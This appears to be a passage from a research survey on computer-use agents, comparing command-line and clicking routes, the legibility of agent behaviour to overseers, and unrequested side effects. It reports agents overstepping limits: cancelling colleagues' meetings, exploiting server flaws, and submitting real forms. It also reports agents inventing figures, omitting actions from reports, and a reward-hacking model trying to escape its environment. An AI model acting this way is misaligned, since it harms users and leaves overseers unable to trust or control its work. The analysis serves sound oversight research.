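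When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 both a browser and a terminal, it took 82% of its actions on the ServiceNow platform in the browser, although its instructions recommended the terminal for working with data. That share overstates its preference, since a task usually takes more actions in a browser. Still, agents that are free to choose don't always choose programs, although Wang and colleagues' agents nearly always did. Having both tools didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved 83.0% of the platform's tasks with both, compared with 79.1% with only the terminal and 77.6% with only the browser.

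Other comparisons show a more consistent advantage for commands in speed than in success:

- Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave both types of agent the same 440 desktop tasks. The best clicking agent passed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%. The command-line figure rose to 69.3% after the researchers extended the agent's set of skills, with guidance from the programs that check the tasks.
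- In *OpenComputer* (2026), clicking agents passed more of 343 shared tasks, but the command-line agent took 141 seconds per task and the clicking agents 288 and 622.
- *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports large leads for command-line agents on phone tasks, in about half as many steps. The researchers chose those 45 tasks to favour commands, and the two groups of agents used different models.
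- An agent trained to combine both methods in *CUA-Universe* (2026) solved a net 41 more of 244 tasks when it had a command line as well as the screen.

The difference in success may also be shrinking. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, gave the same model the same operations through either a screen or a programming interface. In four tests, such as finding a place in a 3D scene, the scores differed by at most four points, and the model scored higher with the screen in two.

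Keeping a strong model to the screen often increases time and expense more than it reduces success, although an agent that combines the screen with other methods well can do better still. Requiring a person's exact route is a much tighter restriction than requiring the screen. In these tests, a web agent could use the search box, the menus or a direct link, and any of these routes counted.

### What the reward contributed

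None of these comparisons varies the training reward. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks and interface, one rewarded for matching human steps and the other for results, and then compare their routes. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the agents' behaviour comes from rewarding results.

The agents in Wang and colleagues' study differed from people in several ways at once. They had different tools, and OpenHands is designed for coding. Language models also learn from a lot of code, so an agent might prefer programs even if its developers had never rewarded outcomes. Bechard and colleagues isolate the effect of the interface for each model, but their results can't show whether a model that struggles with web pages would improve with more practice on them, or which reward that practice should use.

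### Changes that nobody requested

The checks in the ServiceNow study cover only the result the user wanted, not anything else that changed. Bechard and colleagues therefore also audited every request to change data in 2,911 terminal runs and 2,914 tool-use runs with the four large models.

Terminal agents sent such requests in 73.0% of runs and tool-use agents in 47.4%. Much of the extra activity was repeated attempts, since the platforms refused 31% of the terminal agents' requests and only 2% of the tool-use agents'. In some tasks, the user asked only for information, so any change was unrequested. Terminal agents tried to make a change in 9 of their 465 runs of these tasks, and tool-use agents in 2 of 466. In one task, the user asked to see the access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace it.

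Terminal agents also created a duplicate record in 2 of the 200 runs where the task was to create a single new one. One of those two runs passed because the check only tested whether a matching record existed.

An agent with a short list of tools can still be unsafe, despite the lower figures for tool-use agents. In 12 tasks, no tool could reach the data, so the tool-use agent created a script on the platform's server and ran it with the full privileges of its account. This was harder to audit than the direct request a terminal agent would have sent.

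The audit leaves out web agents because their records don't distinguish a click that submits a form from one that opens a menu. So it can't show whether clicking leads to fewer unrequested changes than writing commands. It also counts the changes agents requested rather than the changes that took effect. Benchmarks designed for side effects measure the latter more directly.

### Reviewing programs and clicks

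One advantage of programs over clicks is that an overseer can read a command before it runs and can usually tell what it will change. Route C's single line identifies the meeting to delete, whereas a log of Route A contains four sets of screen coordinates, which mean little without the screenshots.

Most people may find clicks with screenshots easier to follow than commands. Anyone who uses a calendar can see the agent choose "all events" on a menu by mistake. In a command, the same mistake might be one wrong identifier, which only someone who knows the interface would notice. A program can also change hundreds of records at once, whereas an agent that clicks through them one by one gives an observer time to stop it.

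Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues point out that sighted people can easily follow an agent that clicks, and take over when they need to. Blind people, who typically use a keyboard and a screen reader, cannot easily do either. A human-like route therefore helps an overseer only if it resembles the way that overseer works. When the researchers restricted an agent to the keyboard, its success rate fell from 78.3% to 41.7%.

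Agents that work in a terminal don't always leave a shorter record than agents that work in a browser. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Bechard and colleagues' agents averaged 10.8 actions per task in the terminal and 20.2 in the browser, but with GPT-5.4 the terminal agent took slightly more actions than the browser agent. A single terminal action can also contain a whole script.

Wang and colleagues noticed that people checked their work more often when they had produced it with a program than when they worked on the screen, where they could see each result as it appeared. Freelancers who handed an entire task to an AI tool spent much of their time reviewing and debugging, and worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used no AI. However, only about three of the 48 recordings were in that group, and the researchers suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to delegate everything.

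Reviewers can't safely rely on a summary of the agent's steps instead of reading the program. When the agent invented figures for the bills, the summary described a script that extracted data from the receipts, much as the user had asked. The script would presumably have exposed the invention, because it would have shown where the figures came from. None of these studies measured whether reviewers find more errors in programs or in clicks.

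Bechard and colleagues would rely less on reading commands and more on restricting the agent's account, for example by making it read-only when a task only requires finding information. The platform can also log every change, whichever route the agent takes. For the calendar task, the log would show one deleted meeting for Routes A, B and C and a cancelled series for Route D. But the overseer would see this only after the invitations had gone out, unless the platform held the changes for approval.

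## Whether human-like routes are easier to predict and check

Someone overseeing an agent may want to predict its next step, identify its goal, or check that it is doing the task in a normal way. Researchers in robotics and automated planning have shown that a route can make one of these easier and another harder. A human-like route is mainly evidence that the agent is working in a normal way, which it can do while heading for the wrong result.

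### Expected, predictable, legible and readable

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that moving as people expect and making intentions clear are different properties of a robot's motion, and that they often conflict. Roboticists had often assumed that moving as people expect was enough to make a robot's intentions clear.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the conflict between predictable and legible motion with a robot hand reaching for one of two objects. Anyone who knows the goal is the green object would expect the hand to move straight to it, so that motion is predictable. But someone who doesn't know the goal can't tell at first whether the hand is heading for the red object nearby. A path that bends away from the red object looks odd, but it is legible because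 it reveals the goal early. Similarly, people write a diary in their everyday handwriting but take more care when somebody else has to read the result.

Planning researchers also distinguish expected plans from predictable ones. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects for a known goal, and predictable if the steps so far leave few possible ways to finish. In the calendar task, clicking forward and using the search box are both ordinary ways to begin, so either is explicable, but an observer can't foresee which one the agent will choose. A plan that begins strangely and then leaves only one way to finish is predictable from that point on, but not explicable as a whole.

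*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives scores for explicability, predictability and legibility. The table describes these scores in words and also suggests a practical measure of readability, which concerns the record the agent leaves behind.

| Property | The overseer's question | A simple measure |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | Is this how I would expect the agent to do it? | Closeness to the nearest route the observer expects |
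| Predictability | Given the goal, what will it do next? | Few possible ways to finish from here |
| Legibility | What is it trying to achieve? | Few goals that fit the steps so far |
| Readability | Can I follow what it did? | How quickly and accurately reviewers find errors in the record |

An agent that copies people isn't necessarily predictable, because people vary. If 60% of colleagues click "forward", an observer who always guesses "forward" will be right 60% of the time about an agent that reproduces their habits. The same guess will be right nearly every time about an agent trained with a reward for matching human actions, because that reward favours the most common action. The loss of variety makes the agent easier to predict but also leaves it with fewer ways to recover from mistakes.

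### Trading cost against expectation

A designer who wants an agent to behave as people expect has to decide how much efficiency to give up. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, express the choice as

$$\min_{x}\; \text{cost}(x) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(x, x_E),$$

where $x$ is the agent's planned route, $x_E$ is the route the observer expects, and $\alpha$ is the weight on meeting that expectation. Their example is a robot that has to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be the cheapest plan, and with $\alpha$ at zero the robot would do it. A large enough $\alpha$ makes it use the blinds or the switch.

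One more calendar route shows that cost, expectation and legibility can vary independently. On Route E, the agent opens a list of the meeting's individual dates, scrolls to next week, ticks that date, clicks "delete" and confirms. The table assumes that the observer expects Route A. A route's cost is its number of actions, and its distance from Route A is the number of actions that appear in only one of the two routes.

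| Route | Cost | Distance from Route A | When the goal becomes clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the usual clicks) | 4 | 0 | With the last click |
| C (interface command) | 1 | 5 | With the only action, which also deletes the meeting |
| E (list of dates) | 5 | 7 | With the first click, four actions before the deletion |

Route C has the lowest total if $\alpha$ is below 0.6, and Route A has the lowest total above that. Route E never has the lowest total, because it has a higher cost than Route A and is further from what the observer expects. But it is the only one of the three that reveals the goal in time for someone to step in. The formula favors routes the observer expects and doesn't account for how clearly a route reveals the goal.

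The result also depends on whose expectations are used. An administrator who manages calendars with commands all day would expect Route C, so for them the most efficient route would also be the least surprising.

Since designers can't observe expectations directly, Zhang and colleagues estimate them from people's reactions. Volunteers watch a plan one action at a time and label each action with the task it seems to serve, or leave it blank if it makes no sense. A model learns to predict the labels, and a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that get a label. In one example, a rover picks up a box, and the observer expects it to put the box in storage. Instead it moves to a neighbouring square, and the observer can still interpret this as going to look at something. Then it moves straight back, and the observer leaves that action blank.

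Chakraborti and colleagues object that people may understand what an action is for without having expected it. For example, anyone who knows the interface would give Route C full marks for labels, even though it shares no action with Route A. The label measure may be better for oversight, because an overseer who understands the purpose of every step doesn't need to have foreseen it.

### How an ordinary start can hide the goal

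Routes A and D share their first three clicks and differ only at the last menu, so the observer doesn't learn the agent's goal until the damage happens.

Dragan and Srinivasa model an observer's reasoning about goals with Bayes' rule:

$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid G)\,P(G).$$

Here $P(G)$ is the observer's initial probability that the agent has goal $G$, and $P(\xi \mid G)$ is the probability that an agent with that goal would begin with the steps $\xi$. The observer multiplies the two for each goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1 to get the new probabilities.

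Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has misread the instruction and will cancel the whole series. An agent cancelling one meeting starts with the three usual clicks 90% of the time and opens the list of dates 10% of the time. An agent cancelling the series has little use for the list and opens it only 1% of the time. After the three usual clicks, the chance of a misreading is

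$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 11\%.$$

After a single click on the list of dates, it is about 1%. The overseer learns almost nothing from three expected steps but can be nearly certain of the answer after one unusual click.

A user knows which goal they assigned but not whether the agent is pursuing it. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can be explicable and predictable even if its goal isn't the one the observer has in mind. The agent may simply have misread an instruction. Sreedharan and colleagues describe planners that choose steps to hide their goals from an adversary. An agent trying to deceive its overseer could use the same method, and human-like steps would help it hide its goal.

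Making routes more revealing helps only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that moderate departures from expected motion made a robot's goal clearer to novice users, but excessive departures confused them and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found that predictable and legible motion improved performance and increased trust in a physical task that people and a robot did together. This is good evidence for robots that work alongside people. It is weaker evidence for office agents, because their overseers mostly have to find errors, and extra trust could make those overseers check less.

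An agent can also keep its preferred route and change what the observer expects. Sreedharan and colleagues describe agents that do this by explaining the facts that make the route sensible. Before using Route C, an agent could tell the user that it has access to the calendar's interface and that its command will affect only one date. As long as this explanation is true, the command won't surprise the user, and the agent does little extra work.

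### Using deviations as a warning

An overseer could rely on a human-like agent's regularity and investigate whenever the agent takes an unexpected step. Similarly, one participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) described habitually double-checking when the agent's path differed from the one they would have taken.

How much work this saves depends on how often the agent does something odd but harmless. An agent might make a serious mistake in 50 of 1,000 tasks, with a visibly odd step in 30 of those 50. If it otherwise keeps to familiar routes and looks odd in only 5% of the 950 runs without a serious mistake, the overseer investigates about 78 runs to find the 30 mistakes, compared with 505 if the agent chooses its own routes and looks odd in half of those 950 runs. The best argument that human-like routes help oversight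 is probably that they make odd steps rare enough to be worth investigating.

The overseer misses the other 20 mistakes either way, because those runs don't look odd. Training an agent to match people could also make more of its mistakes look ordinary, and the tripwire would then catch fewer than 30.

Consistency might make an agent as easy to predict and check as human-likeness does. Someone who has watched an agent send interface commands a hundred times will expect the next one, even if no colleague works that way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents, some of whom compared the agent with its own normal behaviour rather than a person's. One had learned which things the agent nearly always got right, and others suspected trouble when a run took unusually long.

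### When the expected plan misleads

In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, Hanni and Zhang (2021) tested how expected behaviour affects an observer's beliefs. They recruited 60 people online to monitor a taxi that had to fetch four of eight guests and bring each to a convention centre. Guests who were further away paid twice as much. The researchers told participants that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, and that the taxi had current traffic information. In fact, traffic was heavy, which made long trips a bad idea.

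Each participant saw one of three schedules, one guest at a time, and reported after each guest what they thought the traffic was like.

| Schedule | Payoff | What participants concluded about traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 5.2 | Mixed answers |
| Most expected, with only distant guests | −2.4 | Light, which was wrong |
| Compromise, with one distant guest and then three near ones | 4.2 | Heavy, which was right |

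Participants expected long trips because they wrongly believed the roads were clear, and the taxi confirmed that belief by making those trips. An office agent could mislead its overseer in the same way. If a supplier's bank details have just changed and the agent pays the invoice with the usual clicks, the overseer sees a normal payment and has no reason to ask about the change.

The compromise also seemed easier to follow. Participants rated it less mentally demanding than the most profitable schedule. They also rated it less demanding than the most expected schedule, but that difference was smaller and statistically weaker. Hanni and Zhang suggest that people may constantly expect changes. Their method relies on people revising their expectations as they watch. For example, someone who sees a robot fly will expect it to fly again when that is useful.

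Only 20 people saw each schedule, and the scenario was artificial. A planning model determined which schedule was most expected, so the study varied how expected a plan was without comparing human routes with machine ones. Participants judged the traffic and didn't have to find mistakes by the taxi.

### Reasonable steps and wrong answers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies in which people did have to find mistakes. In each, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of Magentic-UI, a system that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots.

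In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Participants and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The most common error, made in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. The agent looked up prices and compared totals, as a person would have, so nothing about the overall route suggested a mistake inside one of the steps.

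In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using a summary. One design was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. A third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum visitor would bring no guests. With all three designs, participants could also consult the full record.

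| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. For one of them, the agent's resemblance to a person was a reason to accept the mistake. That participant wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

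The comparison between summaries is only suggestive, because each design was used with different tasks. Information about the process also helped some people. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read a particular review to see whether the reviewer had a child. The list of requirements left some participants confused about what the agent had done, and they went back to the full record eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart. A record of the steps seems most useful for spotting what is missing, and most dangerous when a reviewer checks only whether it looks sensible.

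The third study compared the standard record with a new display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct ones. They identified wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the standard record.

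Participants often checked the parts that were easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The new display put green ticks next to the requirements that the agent had classed as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that incorrect ticks added to participants' false confidence, which would mean that making a record easier to read can also make its errors more convincing.

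### Checking code that looks fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the errors themselves, so they knew what there was to find. Thirty-six people used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the checks that came with the task, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

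They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far the checking got in each case:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
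| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, one of them by reading and editing the code. In one task, a billing function ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. This test works whether or not the code looks like something a person would write.

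Participants who found a silent defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it. More experienced programmers also found more of these defects. The advanced group fixed 57% and the beginners 17%, although each of these groups had only six or seven people.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. An odd step by an otherwise human-like agent might also make people briefly more careful, though an unexpected click is a much weaker signal than a failed check with a written explanation.

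### Oversight without watching

In everyday work, often nobody is watching when an agent does something odd. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely followed their agents live. One said of the agent's steps, "I don't care what it does in between." Many put effort into agreeing a plan with the agent before it started, but afterwards they tended to assume it had followed the plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the rest. Some trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about, such as an unfamiliar software library.

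These interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company. Their agents' tasks were also fairly small, so live monitoring was less necessary. People may watch more closely when an agent works for hours on something important. But an overseer who reads only the plan and the result gains little from human-like steps in between.

Familiarity could still make the finished work easier to review. Developers found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and one compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another told the agent to follow the company's coding practices. Both examples support making the result look like what a particular reviewer is used to, which an agent can do without writing the code in the order a person would.

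None of these three studies compared a human-like route with an unusual one. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show reviewers the same mistake at the end of a familiar route and an unfamiliar one, and count how often they catch it in each case. They would also need to include unusual routes with no mistakes, to see how much time reviewers waste on them. The existing evidence suggests the effect could go either way. Some people look harder at a route they wouldn't have taken, and some accept a wrong answer because they would have taken the same route.

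### Readable reasoning and true reasoning

An agent's written reasoning could help an overseer who finds its actions hard to interpret, but training on outcomes alone can make that reasoning hard to read. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more consistent in language but slightly reduced performance.

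A reward that counts words doesn't measure whether the reasoning is true, and false text can be as easy to read as accurate text. A developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and said they sounded very confident anyway. The record of actions can be wrong too. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order when the cart contained two, and the participant believed the log.

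Matching a person's clicks doesn't solve this problem, because the usual matching rewards don't score the content of the reasoning. Rewarding human-sounding reasoning could make the problem worse by encouraging the model to write what a person would have thought instead of what led to its action.

Some critics of process supervision argue that the difficulty is fundamental. Developers want an agent that outperforms people, a record that faithfully reflects how it reached its decisions, and a record that people can understand. The critics say that developers can have any two of these but not all three:

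- A superhuman agent with a faithful record will reason in ways that people can't fully follow.
- A faithful record that people can follow will show the limited and sometimes mistaken reasoning of a less capable agent.
- A superhuman agent with a record that people can follow will be giving them a simplified or misleading account.

The critics' main example is a chess endgame table, a database that gives the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. It covers far too many positions for any short rule to reproduce all its moves. A commentator can say that a move brings the rook into play, which is easy to understand but isn't the full reason the move wins. The critics also warn that readable text can hide information if the model encodes it in word choices that the model can use but a reader can't interpret.

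If they are right, an agent's reasoning should become more human-like as it approaches human skill and less human-like once it exceeds that level. AlphaGo Zero is a partial test. Its network still chose the same move as professionals about half the time, but it may have done so for different reasons.

One reply is that developers don't need superhuman ability straight away. A human-level agent with faithful, readable reasoning would be an improvement on current systems and could do a lot of useful work, including AI safety research. This reply accepts the trade-off by giving up capability. It also requires developers to choose not to build more powerful agents when they could, or governments to stop them. The person who made this reply found that prospect frightening but not impossible.

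The argument is strongest for problems with no short explanation and weaker for much of the work people give office agents. It also depends on treating the record as a full account of the agent's reasoning, but an overseer may need only the part relevant to a decision. For example, an agent that cancels a meeting faster than any person could can still state accurately, in one sentence, which date it is about to delete and who asked it to.

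## Whether copying people prevents side effects

An agent's accurate description of what it is about to delete helps only if somebody reads it. The remaining safety argument for rewarding human-like steps is that an agent that copies people would seldom do damage, so overseers would have less to catch.

Instructions rarely cover what an agent should leave alone. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody could list every limit in advance, so agents have to work out the missing ones from context. In one of their examples, a user wanted one restricted account on a server, but the agent turned on password login for the whole server.

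### Limits that people leave unstated

A demonstration can supply such limits, as the colleague's clicks did in the calendar task. An administrator who recorded the server task would probably have changed the setting for the new account and stopped there. Suppose an agent reaches the last recorded screen, and one of its eight proposals changes a second setting instead of ending the task. GUI-Libra gives the seven proposals that end the task a score of 1 and the other 0.1. The extra change has an advantage of about −2.65, so training makes it much less likely. The designer didn't have to foresee that change or know it was harmful.

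Copying people prevents side effects only if the recording includes the moment when the demonstrator stops. If the recording ends with the last useful click, the agent isn't trained to choose stopping over continuing.

Human behaviour can reveal limits even when nobody recorded it. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a robot usually starts work in a place where people have been acting for some time, so the state of that place already reflects what they want. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have presumably been walking around it. The method scores a guess $\theta$ about people's preferences by how likely people with those preferences would have been to produce the state $s_0$ that the robot finds:

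$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \theta),$$

where the sum runs over every history $h$ of human actions that ends in $s_0$.

Suppose a weekly meeting has been on a team's calendar for 50 weeks, and that each week a team that didn't care about it would have a 5% chance of deleting it, while a team that valued it would have a 0.1% chance. The meeting's chance of lasting all 50 weeks would be about 8% in the first case and 95% in the second. An agent that began by considering both cases equally likely would now be about 93% sure that the team wants to keep the meeting.

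The calculation depends on knowing how the environment works, a limitation that *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes. If the software doesn't let the team delete the meeting, the fact that it still exists is not evidence of what they want.

Shah and colleagues tested their method in small proof-of-concept environments, but their argument supports the idea that human behaviour contains information about side effects. A matching reward uses less of that information. It rewards the path around the vase without representing the vase as something to protect, so if somebody moves the vase, an agent that has learned only the path may walk into it. A language model may still avoid the vase because it knows from its other training that vases break, but that protection doesn't come from the matching reward.

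### Situations that no recording covers

In office work, the obstacle to an agent's task is often something that another person or program is already using. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 tasks in which the agent needed a resource that another task was holding, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. The agents had enough privileges to stop the other task. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the other one failed.

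One agent had to book a room for eight people and invite some clients. It found that the only suitable room was booked for a recurring team meeting, cancelled that meeting, and reported only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations. In 31.9% of all runs that ended in such a takeover, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent did about it.

The researchers built a conflict into every task, so these figures don't measure how often conflicts arise in normal use. But the tasks call for a decision that ordinary demonstrations would leave out. If a colleague recorded a room booking on a day when the room was free, an agent could match every click and never learn what to do when the room is taken. A developer could record people dealing with conflicts, but would have to arrange many kinds of them. Xie and colleagues' tasks alone cover 55 types of resource.

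Some real incidents have also begun when the usual route failed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a token or a fee to reach data;
- using URL shorteners to get around limits in a tool that fetches web pages.

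Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had minimal impact.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes individual cases. A research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a server script, and used the flaw to run commands and finish the calculation. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence and says many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

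Recordings of people using a working form or tool would not have covered either moment. They might still have helped indirectly, because a reward for matching human steps gives no credit for exploiting a server, whereas an outcome reward can give full credit for a calculation completed by doing so. But developers often keep only the recordings that end in success, which excludes people who met an error and gave up. People also get around restrictions themselves, and many use URL shorteners.

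### The right action on the wrong object

An agent can copy a demonstrator's action exactly and still apply it to the wrong thing. One task in SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, is to reply to the latest "packet request" in an inbox that also contains an older request and a newer look-alike from a different sender. If the right email was at the top of the inbox in 95% of a developer's recordings, an agent that always clicks the top email would earn full reward for that click on 95% of those screens without learning to read the sender's name.

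The same problem can arise with text. In the server task, the demonstrator's edit and the agent's edit could give the same setting the same value and differ only in where they appear in the file. A reward based on text similarity, like the one Deng and colleagues use, could give them almost the same score, even though one affects a single account and the other affects every account.

Claude Haiku 4.5 made a related mistake in one of Anthropic's cases. It had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A person used to confirmation pages could easily have done the same.

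People also make changes that a task didn't call for. A support worker might reply to a customer about an outage and then add a comment to the internal ticket, because that is how the team works. If the recording includes the comment, a reward for matching it trains the agent to add one for every user, including those who asked only for the reply. SABench treats this comment as unauthorised. The support worker probably had permission to add it, but the user may not have given the agent permission. None of the studies described above counted such changes in human demonstrations, so they don't show whether people make fewer of them than agents do.

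### Guessing instead of asking

Each of SABench's 201 tasks contains one of four traps. The 11 models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in about half of those runs the change was visible outside the workspace. The table's last column is a prediction based on how matching rewards work, not a result from the benchmark.

| Trap | Example | Runs with an unauthorised change | Likely effect of a matching reward |
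|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Two emails fit the user's description | 38.8% | Encourages a guess unless demonstrators asked |
| Overreach | A linked ticket invites an extra comment | 11.0% | Discourages the comment if demonstrators made none |
| Wrong target | A look-alike email sits nearby | 7.8% | Helps if recordings include look-alikes |
| Cascade | Moving a meeting could notify outside partners | 6.5% | Helps if demonstrators avoided sending notices |

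Every model had instructions to ask a question when a request was ambiguous. Models acted without asking in 76.1% of runs where the target belonged to an email thread, a recurring series or some other linked structure, compared with 10.6% of runs where the target was largely isolated.

Rewarding an agent for matching human steps could make it more likely to guess when it should ask. Suppose two emails fit a request equally well, and the demonstrators, who knew which one they meant, chose each half the time. An agent that guesses matches the recording half the time, so exact matching gives it an average reward of 0.5. An agent that asks which email the user meant gets a reward of 0, because no demonstrator asked. An outcome reward also favors guessing if the attempt ends when the agent asks.

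To reward an agent for asking questions, a developer needs demonstrations by people who were as uncertain as the agent, and the recordings have to include their questions. Screen recordings probably contain few of them, because demonstrators usually know what they want, and when they don't, they may ask a colleague off screen. It can also be hard to tell when a question is necessary. Of 13 supposedly ambiguous tasks, outside reviewers agreed that the agent needed to ask on only 10.

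The benchmark also gives a rough idea of how many unauthorised changes an outcome check misses. On the clear tasks, the published figures imply about 145 runs with an unauthorised change. An outcome reward would have given full reward to about 60 of these, because they did what the user wanted, and nothing to the other 85 or so, which did not. The benchmark's figure of 12.8% of goal-meeting runs with an unauthorised change is a poor guide, because ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions and every run on them counts as meeting the goal.

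Agents that complete tasks about equally often can differ in how often they cause side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the user's goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Newer models have since replaced both.

### What training experiments have compared

None of the studies described here compared how many unrequested changes agents make when trained with a matching reward and when trained with an outcome reward. SABench could be used to measure this, since it scores authorisation separately from success. Until someone runs this comparison, the claim that copying people reduces side effects rests on the argument about unstated limits.

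The closest evidence from training concerns rewards that a model can exploit. According to the Japanese news site ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments where it had found reward hacking or judged it possible. In simulations, the trained model tried to escape its test environment, attack internal systems and alter its own reward function. Anthropic did not see comparably dangerous behaviour in the model before that training, or in its released models.

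This is good evidence that rewarding loopholes can make an agent more willing to do damage elsewhere. It doesn't show that a sound outcome check would have the same effect, or that rewarding the agent for matching human steps would have prevented it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that, in response, Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions.

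### Listing what an agent may change

Developers can also address side effects directly, as SABench's grader does with its list of authorised changes. If $W$ is the set of changes the agent made, then

$$\text{violations} = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}).$$

Here $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the changes the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ contains a few bookkeeping changes that necessarily go with them. A developer could turn this into a training reward by giving credit for a finished task only when no violations remain. Routes B and C would then earn full reward, and Route D would earn none.

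A list of permitted changes is usually shorter than a list of forbidden ones, and it rules out actions nobody thought of. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms. It sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, and the department's system flagged the tip as spam. A rule that allowed only reading would have prohibited the tip without mentioning forms.

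The drawback is that someone has to decide what each task permits. In a blind audit by three reviewers, the majority agreed with SABench's grader on 72 of the 78 changes where there was a clear majority, but the reviewers were divided on others. An assistant might also do something useful that isn't on the list of permitted changes, and the grader would count it as a violation.

Instructions alone don't reliably keep an agent within such limits. In a test on 115 SABench tasks, a policy of confirming changes before making them reduced violations by 52–71% for three models, but lowered their success rates by 13–17 percentage points. Showing a structured preview of each change lowered success rates less, but clearly reduced violations for only one model. Xie and colleagues found that telling agents not to affect existing tasks reduced takeovers but didn't eliminate them.

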